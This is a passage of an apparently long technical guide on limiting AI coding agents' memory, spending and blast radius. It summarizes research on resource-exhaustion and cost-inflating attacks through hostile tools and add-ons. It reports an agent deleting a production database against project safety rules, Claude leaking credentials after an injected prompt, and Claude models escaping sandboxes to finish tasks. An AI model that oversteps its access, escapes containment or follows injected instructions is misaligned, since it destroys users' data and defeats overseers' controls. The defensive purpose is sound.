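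The last line protects against a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself and can use up all the processes the system allows before it reaches any memory limit. Threads count toward this limit too, so a low value can break a parallel build.

Control groups also provide a way to kill orphaned processes that survive a timeout. Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` kills every process in the group, including any that are just starting. This also kills a process that escaped the signal in the earlier Python example by moving to its own process group, because it is still in the same control group.

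None of these limits is on by default. The memory files appear only if the parent group has enabled memory control, and `memory.max` starts at "max", which means no limit. An auditor can read the current values from the same files.

### Why a kill can cost the whole run

Many harnesses run in the same container as the commands they launch and keep the conversation in memory. If a test suite uses too much memory and the OOM killer ends the whole container, the record of what the agent has read, tried and decided can disappear too.

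Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, point out that restarting is also slow and unpredictable. In their measurements, starting the container and agent took 31% to 48% of total task time. Three runs of one task lasted 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. A restarted agent may therefore not find the fix that the interrupted run was about to make.

They also claim that this history cannot be saved or moved, but that depends on the design. A harness can put commands in a separate control group with its own hard limits, so that exceeding them kills only the command. It can also keep the history outside the sandbox. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the second design to free memory. It destroys an idle sandbox while the agent waits for the model, then rebuilds it from saved files before the next command. It does so only when the next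 command needs nothing from a running process, such as an open shell session. In live tests on SWE-bench, 93.4% of the pauses between actions met this condition. Each teardown and rebuild took about two seconds on average and freed about 87 MB, so the method is useful mainly when memory is scarce.

### How much memory coding agents use

Zheng and colleagues measured 144 runs of Claude Code on software-engineering tasks, with no resource limits. They ran 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, and repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5. The harness used about 185 MB of memory. Almost all memory use above that came from the commands it launched, and the amount depended far more on the command than on the tool. Git operations added 13.5 MB on average, while the largest 5% of test runs added at least 518 MB with Haiku.

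In the most extreme run, on a medical-imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the run's average of 264 MB. Such bursts lasted one or two seconds. Peaks in other tasks were as low as 197 MB. The true peaks may be somewhat higher than reported, because the researchers sampled memory once a second.

Memory could also build up over a run. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in consecutive shell calls. Zheng and colleagues call this a retry loop, although their definition may also count an agent that sensibly reruns the tests after each edit. In the worst case, 502 MB from earlier attempts was still in use. A memory limit that is high enough for the first test run can therefore be too low for a later one.

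Because of the bursts, reserving for the worst case wastes memory. If each agent reserves 4 GB, a machine with 128 GB holds 32 agents. At the 264 MB average of the extreme run, they would use about 8.4 GB, or 7% of the memory. Processors were not the constraint, since average processor use would stay below 36% on the researchers' 24-core machine even with 64 agents, which would fit at 2 GB each.

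More agents fit if they share the memory. A hundred agents at rest need about 18.5 GB, and the remaining 109.5 GB is enough for 28 of them to reach 4 GB at once. Zheng and colleagues found that peak demand occurred less than 2% of the time, so on average about two agents would be at their peak. This calculation assumes that the bursts are independent. Agents that start similar tasks together may all run their tests at once, and the machine can then run out of memory even though no agent has exceeded its own limit.

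### Limits that an agent can respond to

Zheng and colleagues propose a separate limit for each command. A wrapper around the shell creates a control group when a command starts, records the command's peak memory use and removes the group afterwards. Before running a command, the agent can declare whether it expects high or low memory use, and the wrapper sets the soft limit to match. If the kernel kills the command, the wrapper adds a message with the peak memory use and a suggestion to reduce the command's scope. Small programs inside the kernel slow or freeze low-priority commands when memory runs short, which is meant to make kills rare.

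The preliminary test replayed three recorded memory traces at 50 times their original speed. Together they needed about 1,233 MB but were limited to 1,100 MB. Without the new controls, the kernel killed one of the three processes. With them, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer than it otherwise would have. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the controls reduced the latency of the slowest 5% of the high-priority process's memory requests from about 71 milliseconds to 50. No model took part, so these tests provide no evidence of whether agents declare their needs accurately or respond well to the messages. The kernel part also required patches that Linux had not yet accepted.

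A harness can add the message without those patches. It can read the group's kill counter before and after each command and, if the number has risen, return something like this:

```
KILLED: pytest reached its 4 GB memory limit after 38 seconds.
The tests did not finish, so this is not a test failure.
Run one test file at a time, or use fewer parallel workers.
```

With a soft limit, a command that needs more memory may slow to a crawl instead of failing. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of AgentCgroup on a machine with 8 GB of memory, where commands classed as small had a soft limit of 400 MB. A batch of data-analysis tasks took 293 minutes, compared with 43 minutes with no memory management and 8 minutes with TenonAgent. The comparison comes from TenonAgent's developers, and it replayed recorded commands, so no agent could notice the delay and ask for more memory. But Heo also recommends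 a soft limit only where another program watches the group and can give it more memory or stop it. A developer without such a program is better off with a hard limit and a clear error message.

A slowdown can also lead an agent to the wrong conclusion. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that make programs faster by timing different versions. If other agents take half the processors while the better version is being timed, the agent may discard it. *TideSand* aims to protect tool-call fidelity, meaning that a command gives the same result in about the same time as it would with its full resources reserved.

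TideSand protects fidelity by delaying commands before they start. It sits between the agent and the model, and when the model replies with a demanding tool call, it holds back that part of the reply until the machine has room. To the agent, this looks like a slow model. TideSand uses the agent's last three demanding commands to estimate how much processor time a new one will need. If memory runs short, it moves the memory of waiting agents to disk and reads it back before their next command.

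Such a delay does not count against the command's timeout, because the command has not started. It could still exceed a time limit on the model's reply, such as Codex's default of five minutes without data.

On three benchmarks with two models, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a system that reserved each agent's full allocation. Overcommitting the machine, by admitting more agents than it could fully serve, sometimes gave even higher throughput but distorted the timings. Li and colleagues rescored identical solutions to 32 program-speed tasks under each system. Scores changed by an average of 77% (standard deviation 278%) with overcommitting, −4% (standard deviation 14%) with TideSand, and 1% (standard deviation 5%) in a repeat with full reservations.

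Li and colleagues also report that TideSand preserved timings better than AgentCgroup. However, their copy of AgentCgroup could not create a separate group for each command and used a fixed rule to imitate the agent's response to feedback, so the comparison leaves the original proposal largely untested.

When an unexpected burst does overload the machine, TideSand can restore a sandbox to its state before a command ran and rerun the command later, which it did for fewer than 0.5% of calls. Restoring the sandbox does not undo a payment or an email the command has already sent, so a developer would have to exclude such commands from rollback.

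### How headroom changes the results

Headroom is the gap between what a task is expected to need and the hard limit. The best evidence on its effects is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic began investigating when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to whether the model could solve the task.

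Container software has two settings for each resource: a guaranteed allocation that it reserves in advance and a hard limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended value, which left no headroom, so a momentary spike in memory could end a run. The leaderboard used another provider, which let containers briefly exceed their allocation.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows the two extremes and the point at which the pattern changed:

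| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No difference beyond noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score. According to Anthropic, most of the runs that crashed under strict limits were not on track to solve the task anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. Anthropic attributes it to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

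One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, including pandas and scikit-learn. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favors models that happen to try a low-memory approach first, even if the others would solve the problem equally well on a larger machine.

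The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied only memory there, running 227 problems ten times each. Scores were 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory, but Anthropic gives no significance test for the difference. The main result had the same direction for other Claude models, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. The main experiment scaled all the recommended resources, including processors, so it does not isolate the effect of memory.

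Anthropic advises anyone choosing a model from a leaderboard to be skeptical of differences below 3 percentage points unless the resource settings are documented and match. Those settings include the time limit, which Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since raised to eight hours.

### A procedure for setting the limits

The figure of three times the recommendation applies to one benchmark, and its recommended amounts may already include some slack. A team can find the right headroom for its own agent with the same kind of experiment:

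1. Choose a few dozen representative tasks, including long ones in which the agent reruns tests many times. Run each several times with far more memory than it should need, and record the peak for each command from `memory.peak`, which catches spikes between samples.
2. Lower the hard limit in steps and repeat the same tasks at each step, until kills become common or the success rate falls.
3. Set the hard limit one step above that point. Set the guaranteed allocation separately, near what the agent uses in ordinary work.
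4. Log every kill in production, with the command, its peak memory, the limit and what the agent did next. Repeat the test when the model, the harness or the project changes.

The kernel counts cached file data as part of a group's memory, so the recorded peak alone is not a good limit. Heo notes that a program writing a large download to disk can fill all available memory even though it would run just as well with much less. Only the second step shows how much memory the command needs.

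Here is a made-up result for 40 tasks with five runs each:

| Hard limit | Runs with a kill | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 200 | 124 |
| 8 GB | 0 of 200 | 126 |
| 4 GB | 3 of 200 | 122 |
| 2 GB | 21 of 200 | 109 |

4 GB is the sensible choice if the three kills were harmless. If each came from running the whole test suite in parallel, and the agent then finished with fewer workers, the limit worked as intended. If the killed command was the project's compiler, the team needs more than 4 GB for that project.

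The number of kills is clearer evidence than the success rate, because chance could explain the drop from 124 to 109 solved runs but not the rise from 0 to 21 kills. At a success rate near 50%, a team would need about 1,100 runs per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point drop. About 170 runs per setting would be enough to tell Anthropic's highest and lowest infrastructure error rates apart. The kill count understates the harm, though, because an agent may abandon a good approach after one failure, or never try it if its instructions mention the limit.

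When several agents share a machine, their guaranteed allocations must fit in memory together, but their hard limits can add up to more than the machine has. With a guarantee of 1 GB and a hard limit of 4 GB, the earlier machine could hold a hundred agents instead of 32. The team should then test the full number of agents at once, including a run in which they all have the same task. Zhang and colleagues used identical tasks to make the memory peaks coincide, and the unmanaged system had many out-of-memory failures.

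### Hostile use

This procedure measures what an agent needs for ordinary work, but not what happens when a malicious web page or package gets the agent to use as much as it can. A normal command needs 4 GB for two seconds, but a hostile one can hold it for as long as its timeout allows. If the same malicious page reaches a hundred agents, their bursts are no longer independent, and 28 at once would fill the machine in the example. A fixed reservation for every agent would withstand this, but the machine would then fit only 32 agents.

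Basing limits on what an agent says it needs gives no protection, because a compromised agent can always claim to need the most. The limits must also be out of the agent's reach, because a command that can write to the files that set its own limit can raise that limit. Heo advises against giving a restricted user write access to those files. A limit on the parent group still holds whatever limits are set below it. However, Heo describes the kernel's memory accounting as "not completely water-tight."

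An attacker can also target resources that a memory limit does not cover. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defense against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, also restricts tokens, model calls and tool calls. A team can test its memory and processor limits by running hostile programs in the sandbox that allocate memory without end, keep every processor busy or start copies of themselves. The limits pass if the other agents on the machine keep working at normal speed and the harness reports each kill.

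## Budgets for the whole run

An agent can stay under every per-action limit and still run up a large bill, because those limits do not restrict how many actions it takes. A run budget caps the total tokens, money, steps or time that one run may use.

### Why limits on single calls are not enough

If a harness caps each reply at M tokens and a run takes n replies, the run can output at most n × M tokens. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, 40 replies can total 655,360 tokens. If the context window is large enough to keep them all, the model also re-reads 12.8 million tokens of its own earlier text across the run. Other limits multiply in the same way. Forty commands with a ten-minute timeout can take almost seven hours, and forty results capped at 30,000 characters can add about 300,000 tokens.

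A run budget can count any of four quantities, and each leaves something out:

| Budget | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Model calls, or turns with a tool call | The size of each step, which may be 5,000 tokens or 500,000 |
| Tokens | Input and output over all model calls | Differences in price, such as cached tokens at a tenth of the usual rate |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by their prices, plus any tool fees the harness knows about | Fees it does not know about, and work on the user's own machines |
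| Time | Minutes since the run began | How fast the agent spends, for example through parallel subagents |

For most users, a money budget comes closest to what they want to limit. A step cap is a useful backup because it still works if the harness has the wrong prices. Any budget has to count subagents, summarizing calls and retries, since an agent that exhausts its budget could otherwise continue through uncounted calls.

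### What hostile tools and add-ons have achieved

OWASP, a community project that publishes lists of software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) groups it with resource exhaustion and economic denial of service, in which an attacker runs up the victim's costs. Several experiments have shown which limits fail to stop such attacks.

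A cap on each reply does not cap the total output of a run. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected six models to a hostile tool server that prolonged each task over several calls. No reply could exceed 16,384 tokens, but on one set of tasks Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per request, compared with 87 normally, or 658 times as many. On another set, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 315 times as many as usual. In 96.2% of Llama's runs, the attack worked and the agent still completed the task. Its normal success rate was 98.1%, so checking the final answers would have revealed almost nothing. The ratios are so high partly because the tasks were simple and normally need very little text.

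Zhou and colleagues also tried capping the total tokens and tool calls in a session. The caps limited the cost, but for most models the attack still worked within them. A run budget therefore limits the loss without detecting the attack, and an attacker can use whatever the budget allows beyond the needs of ordinary tasks.

A budget that counts only output would miss much of the cost. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) installed a hostile add-on in a full OpenClaw deployment with real billing. Across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median input rose to between 2.7 and 16.4 times its normal level. Some agents wrote scripts to handle the pointless work, which kept their replies short, but they still incurred charges for re-reading the history. Other agents spent heavily on reasoning and on recovering from errors. Dong and Lu also warn that add-ons can start on a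 schedule, although they turned this off in their tests. A budget for each run does not limit the number of runs, so a scheduled agent also needs a daily cap on the account.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied hostile results that stay in the history. Of the 69 attack sessions they could price, 51 cost more than $0.10 and one reached $3.40. The most expensive of the nine ordinary sessions they could price cost $0.025. An output cap does not limit how often the model re-reads a hostile result. Counting calls to each tool separately does not solve this either, because some attacks spread their work over several tools.

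Some agents are vulnerable because of flaws in their own software. Zhang and colleagues cite AgentDoS, a study that used automated testing to find 36 resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. According to Dong and Lu, such flaws can exhaust system resources. A token budget does not count those resources, so the memory, processor and time limits are still needed.

### Reserving the cost of each call in advance

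A harness that checks its budget only after each call can overshoot, because by then the provider has already charged for the call. *Bounded Autonomy* avoids this by reserving the worst-case cost first. Before each call, the harness counts the tokens in the prompt and adds the longest reply it will allow. If that amount does not fit in the remaining budget, it does not send the call. After the call, it charges the actual use and releases the rest. The accounts always add up to the cap:

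```
cap = spent + reserved + unspent ordinary budget + unspent recovery budget
```

Reservations also prevent two subagents from using the same part of the token budget. If a call ends without a clear result, for example after a lost connection, its reservation stays in place until the harness has a record of what the provider charged.

At the start of a run, the harness sets aside part of the token budget for subtasks that run out of tokens, get stuck or hit a temporary failure. All retries in the run share this recovery budget, which is never refilled. If each failure came with a fresh budget, an attacker could get unlimited tokens by causing failures.

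Suppose the cap is 500,000 tokens with a 20% recovery share, twice the share used in the paper's tests. That leaves 400,000 tokens for ordinary work. The harness allows replies of up to 16,000 tokens, and before the second call a tool returns the full 512 KiB log from the earlier examples:

| Call | Prompt | Reserved | Actually used | Ordinary budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 21,000 | 379,000 |
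| 2, with the log | 152,000 | 168,000 | 154,000 | 225,000 |
| 3 | 155,000 | 171,000 | 157,000 | 68,000 |
| 4 | 158,000 | Refused, as it needs 174,000 | 0 | 68,000 |

The harness starts recovery instead of sending the fourth call, which could have brought the total to 506,000 tokens. A harness that only checked whether any tokens were left would have sent it. For recovery, the harness builds a new 15,000-token context with the confirmed results so far but not the log. The first recovery call reserves 31,000 tokens and uses 17,000, so 83,000 remain for all further recovery in the run. The 68,000 ordinary tokens are available to later subtasks but not to the interrupted one.

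The new context has to include whatever the rest of the task depends on. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two model providers on 12 tasks that needed earlier results. When the harness deleted those results, the agents solved 2 of the 12 tasks with each provider. When it replaced them with short lists of facts, the agents solved 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

The same accounting works in dollars if the harness reserves enough to pay for each prompt at the uncached price, in case the cache fails. The main drawback is that the harness may refuse a call that would have fit the budget, because reservations are usually much larger than the actual cost. A lower cap on each reply makes the reservations smaller but can cut off a long answer.

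*Bounded Autonomy* also gives each subtask its own budget, based on records of ordinary runs. The estimate starts from the 95th percentile of what the tasks needed, then applies a further adjustment and a 2% margin. It excludes runs that stopped early, because they give only a lower bound on what the task needed. A developer who sets a single cap for the whole run should exclude them for the same reason. Each subtask receives its budget only once, even after a retry or a new plan.

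### What the accounting achieved in tests

The researchers tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated user and changes records such as flight bookings. They compared it with an agent that had the same plan for each task but none of the new controls. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash, with the heaviest version of each attack:

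| Condition | Tokens per task without the controls | Tokens per task with them | Success without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% → 76% |
| One result enlarged by 512 KiB | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Up to four injected messages of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% → 43% |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% → 48% |

The controls did not harm ordinary work overall, although success fell by up to 5 points in some task categories and rose by up to 10 in others. They saved the most tokens in the attack that enlarged a single tool result, where use stayed between 201,000 and 219,000 tokens regardless of the injection's size. An output cap would also have contained that attack, and the system limits the size of tool results, so the test does not isolate the effect of the accounting.

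With repeated messages, the controls cut token use by 22.5%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Dividing tokens by the success rate gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task without the controls and 495,000 with them. The budget therefore limited the tokens lost on each attempt but did not reduce the number used per completed task.

Averaged over all strengths of each attack, the system completed 55% to 64% of tasks with recovery and 21% to 31% without it, a gain of 24 to 41 percentage points. A strict budget with no recovery would therefore have caused much of the disruption that an attacker wants. Recovery used 19% to 39% of the tokens set aside for it, so a 10% reserve was enough in these tests.

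The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the harness and that every model and tool call passes through it. It also requires a task graph, prepared in advance, that lists the subtasks, their order and how to check that each is complete. An airline can write such a graph for changing a booking and check the result in its own database. No such list exists for finding out why a program is slow. A developer could still use the reservations and the recovery share for that task, but would need another way to measure progress.

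### Budgets that grow with progress

A fixed cap has to be high enough for the longest legitimate task, which gives a runaway agent the same amount to waste. Zhang and colleagues tested a cap that starts at $0.10 and rises to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent reaches milestones. The harness checks each milestone itself rather than relying on claims of progress from the model or a tool. On 24 ordinary workflows with Mistral Small 4, the agent completed 22 under the rising cap and 13 under a fixed cap of $0.10, which interrupted nine. The average cost was $0.113 with the rising cap and $0.099 with the fixed one.

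The experiment did not include a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have done just as well on these tasks. But the rising cap still stops a run with no verified progress at $0.10. For a coding agent, a milestone could be a test that failed at the start and now passes, as long as the agent cannot edit the test.

Step caps can be even more disruptive. In one setting, Zhang and colleagues allowed only five tool-use turns in a row. This cap stopped all 60 of their longer workflows, which needed 8 to 12 steps, at the sixth turn. When they enforced the cap only if the context was also growing abnormally, it stopped none of them, but they had developed the new rule on the same 60 runs.

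### Detecting loops

Most runaway agents are stuck in a loop rather than under attack. An agent may keep rerunning a failing command, keep searching for a file that does not exist, or switch back and forth between two versions of the same line. A budget eventually ends such a run, but a loop detector can end it much earlier.

*Bounded Autonomy* looks for identical calls, repeated errors and stretches without verified progress. It uses fixed rules over the most recent calls, so it needs no extra model call. A simple version for a coding agent could work like this:

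```
key = hash(tool name, cleaned result, state of the project files)
if key has appeared 3 times in the last 20 calls: warn the model
if key has appeared 5 times in the last 20 calls: stop and save the work
```

Cleaning removes details that change every time, such as timestamps and process numbers. The key omits the arguments because Kraishan's agents rarely repeated a call with identical arguments. If an agent edits a file and reruns the tests, the project files have changed, so the detector does not count a repeat even when the same test fails. If the agent keeps switching the file between the same two versions, the old keys recur and the count rises.

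The detector should ignore checks on background commands, which need their own limit. The thresholds here are examples. A developer can test them on recorded runs to see how many successful runs they would have stopped. The warning should suggest a different action, since Panthi and Abdelfattah found that warnings helped only when they listed other tools to try.

This kind of detector misses an agent that makes a new but useless edit each time. A stricter rule could also stop agents that sensibly rerun the tests after each edit, as some of Zheng and colleagues' agents may have done.

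### Showing the agent its budget

An agent that can see its remaining budget may plan better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this on web-search agents. After every tool result, the harness added a short note with the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. The agent also received general advice at the start on how to search with a large or small budget. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

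| Budget shown to the agent | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

An agent with the note and a limit of 10 calls per tool did about as well as one without the note and a limit of 100, and it cost 31.3% less. When both had the same limit, the agent with the note was more accurate but cost more. In tests of three models on three sets of questions, the note raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are within the variation between runs, and all three models date from 2025.

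Agents without the note used only about 14 of their 100 searches on average, often because they concluded that they had finished or were stuck. Adding the note increased their use of large budgets. A developer who shows an agent a large budget should therefore expect higher usage.

An agent that knows its remaining budget may not know how much the task still needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, could estimate how much more a task would cost. It replayed each model's own runs and, at every turn, asked the model to give a range for the remaining cost or say that the task was impossible. On successful SWE-bench runs, the best model's range contained the true remaining cost only 44% of the time. When the models were wrong, they usually underestimated the cost. On runs that eventually failed, they still called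 the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the tokens.

Their warnings were still useful. Stopping each run as soon as the model labeled it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If failed runs account for 40% of a team's spending, that would cut the bill by 11% to 26%, before subtracting the cost of asking the model. Lin and colleagues asked in separate calls, each of which processes the history again. Asking every ten turns would cost less but catch failures later.

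An agent can also plan around its budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a planner that predicts whether further tool calls will serve the agent's goal and keeps the run within a hard budget, without retraining the model. *AllocBench* (2026) lists related methods, including some that estimate the benefit of a tool call before making it.

### Ending a run without losing the work

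When Claude Code reaches its turn cap, as noted earlier, the model gets no chance to respond. A harness can avoid this by warning the agent while it still has enough budget to write a report. The final report is itself a model call that reads the whole history, so the reserve has to grow with the context:

```
warn when  budget left  <  cost of one more working call + cost of the final report
```

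Suppose the context is 60,000 tokens, replies can be up to 16,000, and the output cap limits a tool result to 7,500. One more working call can use 76,000 tokens and increase the context to 83,500. The final call, with a report of up to 4,000 tokens, can then use 87,500. The harness therefore has to warn the agent when about 163,500 tokens are left, almost a third of a 500,000-token cap. A fixed warning at 90% of the cap would come too late. After the warning, the harness can allow one last call to finish an edit and then turn off the tools, so the model can only write its report.

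The harness should also save work during the run, since the report may fail too. For a coding agent, it can commit the files to a separate branch after each milestone and keep the full log outside the sandbox. Neither step needs a model call, so both still work after the budget runs out.

A person may then want to extend the budget. The request should be based on the harness's own records, since the models in the *BAGEN* tests were poor judges of how much they still needed:

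```
PAUSED: $4.00 of the $5.00 budget used after 62 turns.
Done: 9 of the 12 failing tests now pass. Saved on branch agent/fix-auth.
Not done: 3 tests in test_session.py. The last 8 turns fixed none of them.
Choose: add $2.00, finish with a report, or give new instructions.
```

The third line may matter most, because it suggests that more money alone will not help. The pause comes at $4.00 so that the agent can still write its report if the person declines. The harness also needs a time limit for the person's answer, after which it defaults to the report.

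If the provider deletes the cached history during the wait, 150,000 tokens of history in the next call cost $0.45 instead of about $0.05, at the earlier example prices. If the person is likely to be away for hours, finishing the report and starting a new run from it may be cheaper.

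## Limiting what an action can damage

A command that deletes a database can finish in a second, print one line and cost less than a cent, so it stays within every limit on output, time, memory and money. Its blast radius is everything it could change or destroy before it is stopped.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown because agents receive more access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

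### A bound on the damage

For an agent that changes records one at a time, the damage has a simple upper bound:

```
damage ≤ min( R, v × t )
```

The number of records an agent can damage depends on how many it can reach, how many it can change per second, and how long it runs before something stops it. Suppose an agent with access to 100,000 records deletes five a second by mistake, and a person notices and stops it after ten minutes. By then it can have deleted 3,000 records. If the database allows only 50 deletions per run, the agent has to stop after ten seconds, and the loss is 50 records.

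| Situation | Most records lost |
|---|---|
| Five deletions a second, noticed after ten minutes | 3,000 |
| The same, noticed after two minutes | 600 |
| The same as the first row, with access to one customer's 400 records | 400 |
| The same as the first row, with a quota of 50 records per run | 50 |
| One command that empties the whole table | 100,000 |
| The same command, with a quota of 50 records per run | 50 |

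The formula doesn't include an output cap. A two-minute timeout would stop a single deletion script after 600 records, but the agent could start another. Only the reach and the quota limit the damage from a command that empties the table at once, since neither the timeout nor the person watching makes a difference there.

The formula treats all records as equal, which they rarely are. Deleting one customer may also delete that customer's bookings and invoices, and one email can go to 10,000 people. A developer therefore has to count the effects of an action, including the ones it sets off elsewhere.

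### A production database lost in one call

PocketOS, a small company that makes car-rental software, lost its production database in April 2026. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its volume-level backups with a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

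*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by the company's founder, Crane, survives in an anonymous copy that gives more detail. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that the company had created for managing domain names, and Crane did not know that the token could also delete production data. The project's instructions included safety rules, but they did not prevent the deletion.

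Railway's own write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to the whole account. It also explains that the web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, while the API the agent called deleted the volume immediately.

Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts differ on the tokens and the backups. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the option was not obvious when creating one. Crane believed that the recent backups were gone. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept off-site copies. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. By then he had restored a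 three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Faster detection would not have helped, since Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes. Almost any rate limit on destructive calls would have allowed one call, though Crane criticizes Railway for having no such limit. A token restricted to domain names would have blocked the deletion. So would a confirmation step outside the agent's control, if the person asked to confirm had read the request. The 48-hour delay would have turned the data loss into a short outage, and Railway has since extended it to its programming interface. This is probably the more valuable fix, because it also protects customers whose agents are supposed to be able to delete volumes.

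Each of the common measures reduces a different part of the damage and leaves something uncovered:

| Measure | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow file and network access | Reach | Files in the permitted folder, and data sent to permitted sites |
| Short-lived credentials for one resource | Reach and time | Misuse of that resource while the credential is valid |
| Separate test and production systems | Reach | Changes that the team later copies to production |
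| Quotas on writes | Total number of changes | Serious harm from a few changes |
| Rate limits | Changes per second | A single bulk command |
| Dry runs | The chance of a wrong action | Effects that the preview omits |
| Approval | The chance of a wrong action | Requests that people approve without reading |
| Snapshots and undo | How long the damage lasts | Sent messages and leaked data |

### Narrowing what the agent can reach

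File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then gain network access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore restricts both. By default, it lets shell commands write only inside the current project folder and connect only to approved servers.

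Access to a folder can also be partial. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option suits an agent that files documents, although the agent can presumably still overwrite a file with incorrect content.

Default permissions often allow more than a task needs. In GitHub's agent workflows, the sandbox makes system folders read-only and limits network access by domain, but it leaves the home directory writable and passes in every environment variable, where developers often store passwords and tokens. An auditor should list the credentials an agent can read and the folders and sites it can reach.

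A list of approved sites can allow more than it appears to. Anthropic describes a case, reported by an outside researcher, in which files from a Cowork user's workspace could end up in a stranger's account on Anthropic's own service. The sandbox had to allow connections to that service because Cowork depends on it. Anthropic now treats each approved domain as permission to use every function the domain offers, and it accepts requests from the sandbox only if they carry that session's token.

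Credentials need particular care because the model may hand them over when asked. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the prompt came from the user, its source gave no obvious sign of an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access protect against this.

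Credentials are safest when they never enter the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the agent gets a restricted credential that works only with an intermediary program. That program checks that the agent is pushing code to the permitted branch, then adds the real GitHub token. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a single-session token that Anthropic can revoke separately.

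An expiry time on a token limits t in the formula. A token valid for 15 minutes still allows 4,500 deletions at five a second, so a short expiry time helps mainly when a token leaks or someone forgets to delete it. Restricting the token to one table or one project limits the damage more.

Separating test and production systems works only if their credentials are separate too. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but its token covered both. Replit, a company whose agent builds applications for users, had introduced such a separation after an earlier loss. According to its documentation on production databases, the agent now cannot modify live data. However, when the user publishes, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. If the agent deletes a column during development and nobody notices, publishing deletes the column in production too.

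All these boundaries have to hold against a capable agent that is trying to finish its task. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The company writes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding paths that nobody thought to forbid. It therefore makes sense to limit access at the resource as well, for example with a read-only database account.

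### Quotas, rate limits and dry runs

A quota has to count records, because one call can change a million of them. A program between the agent and the database can enforce it with a transaction, a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards as a whole:

```
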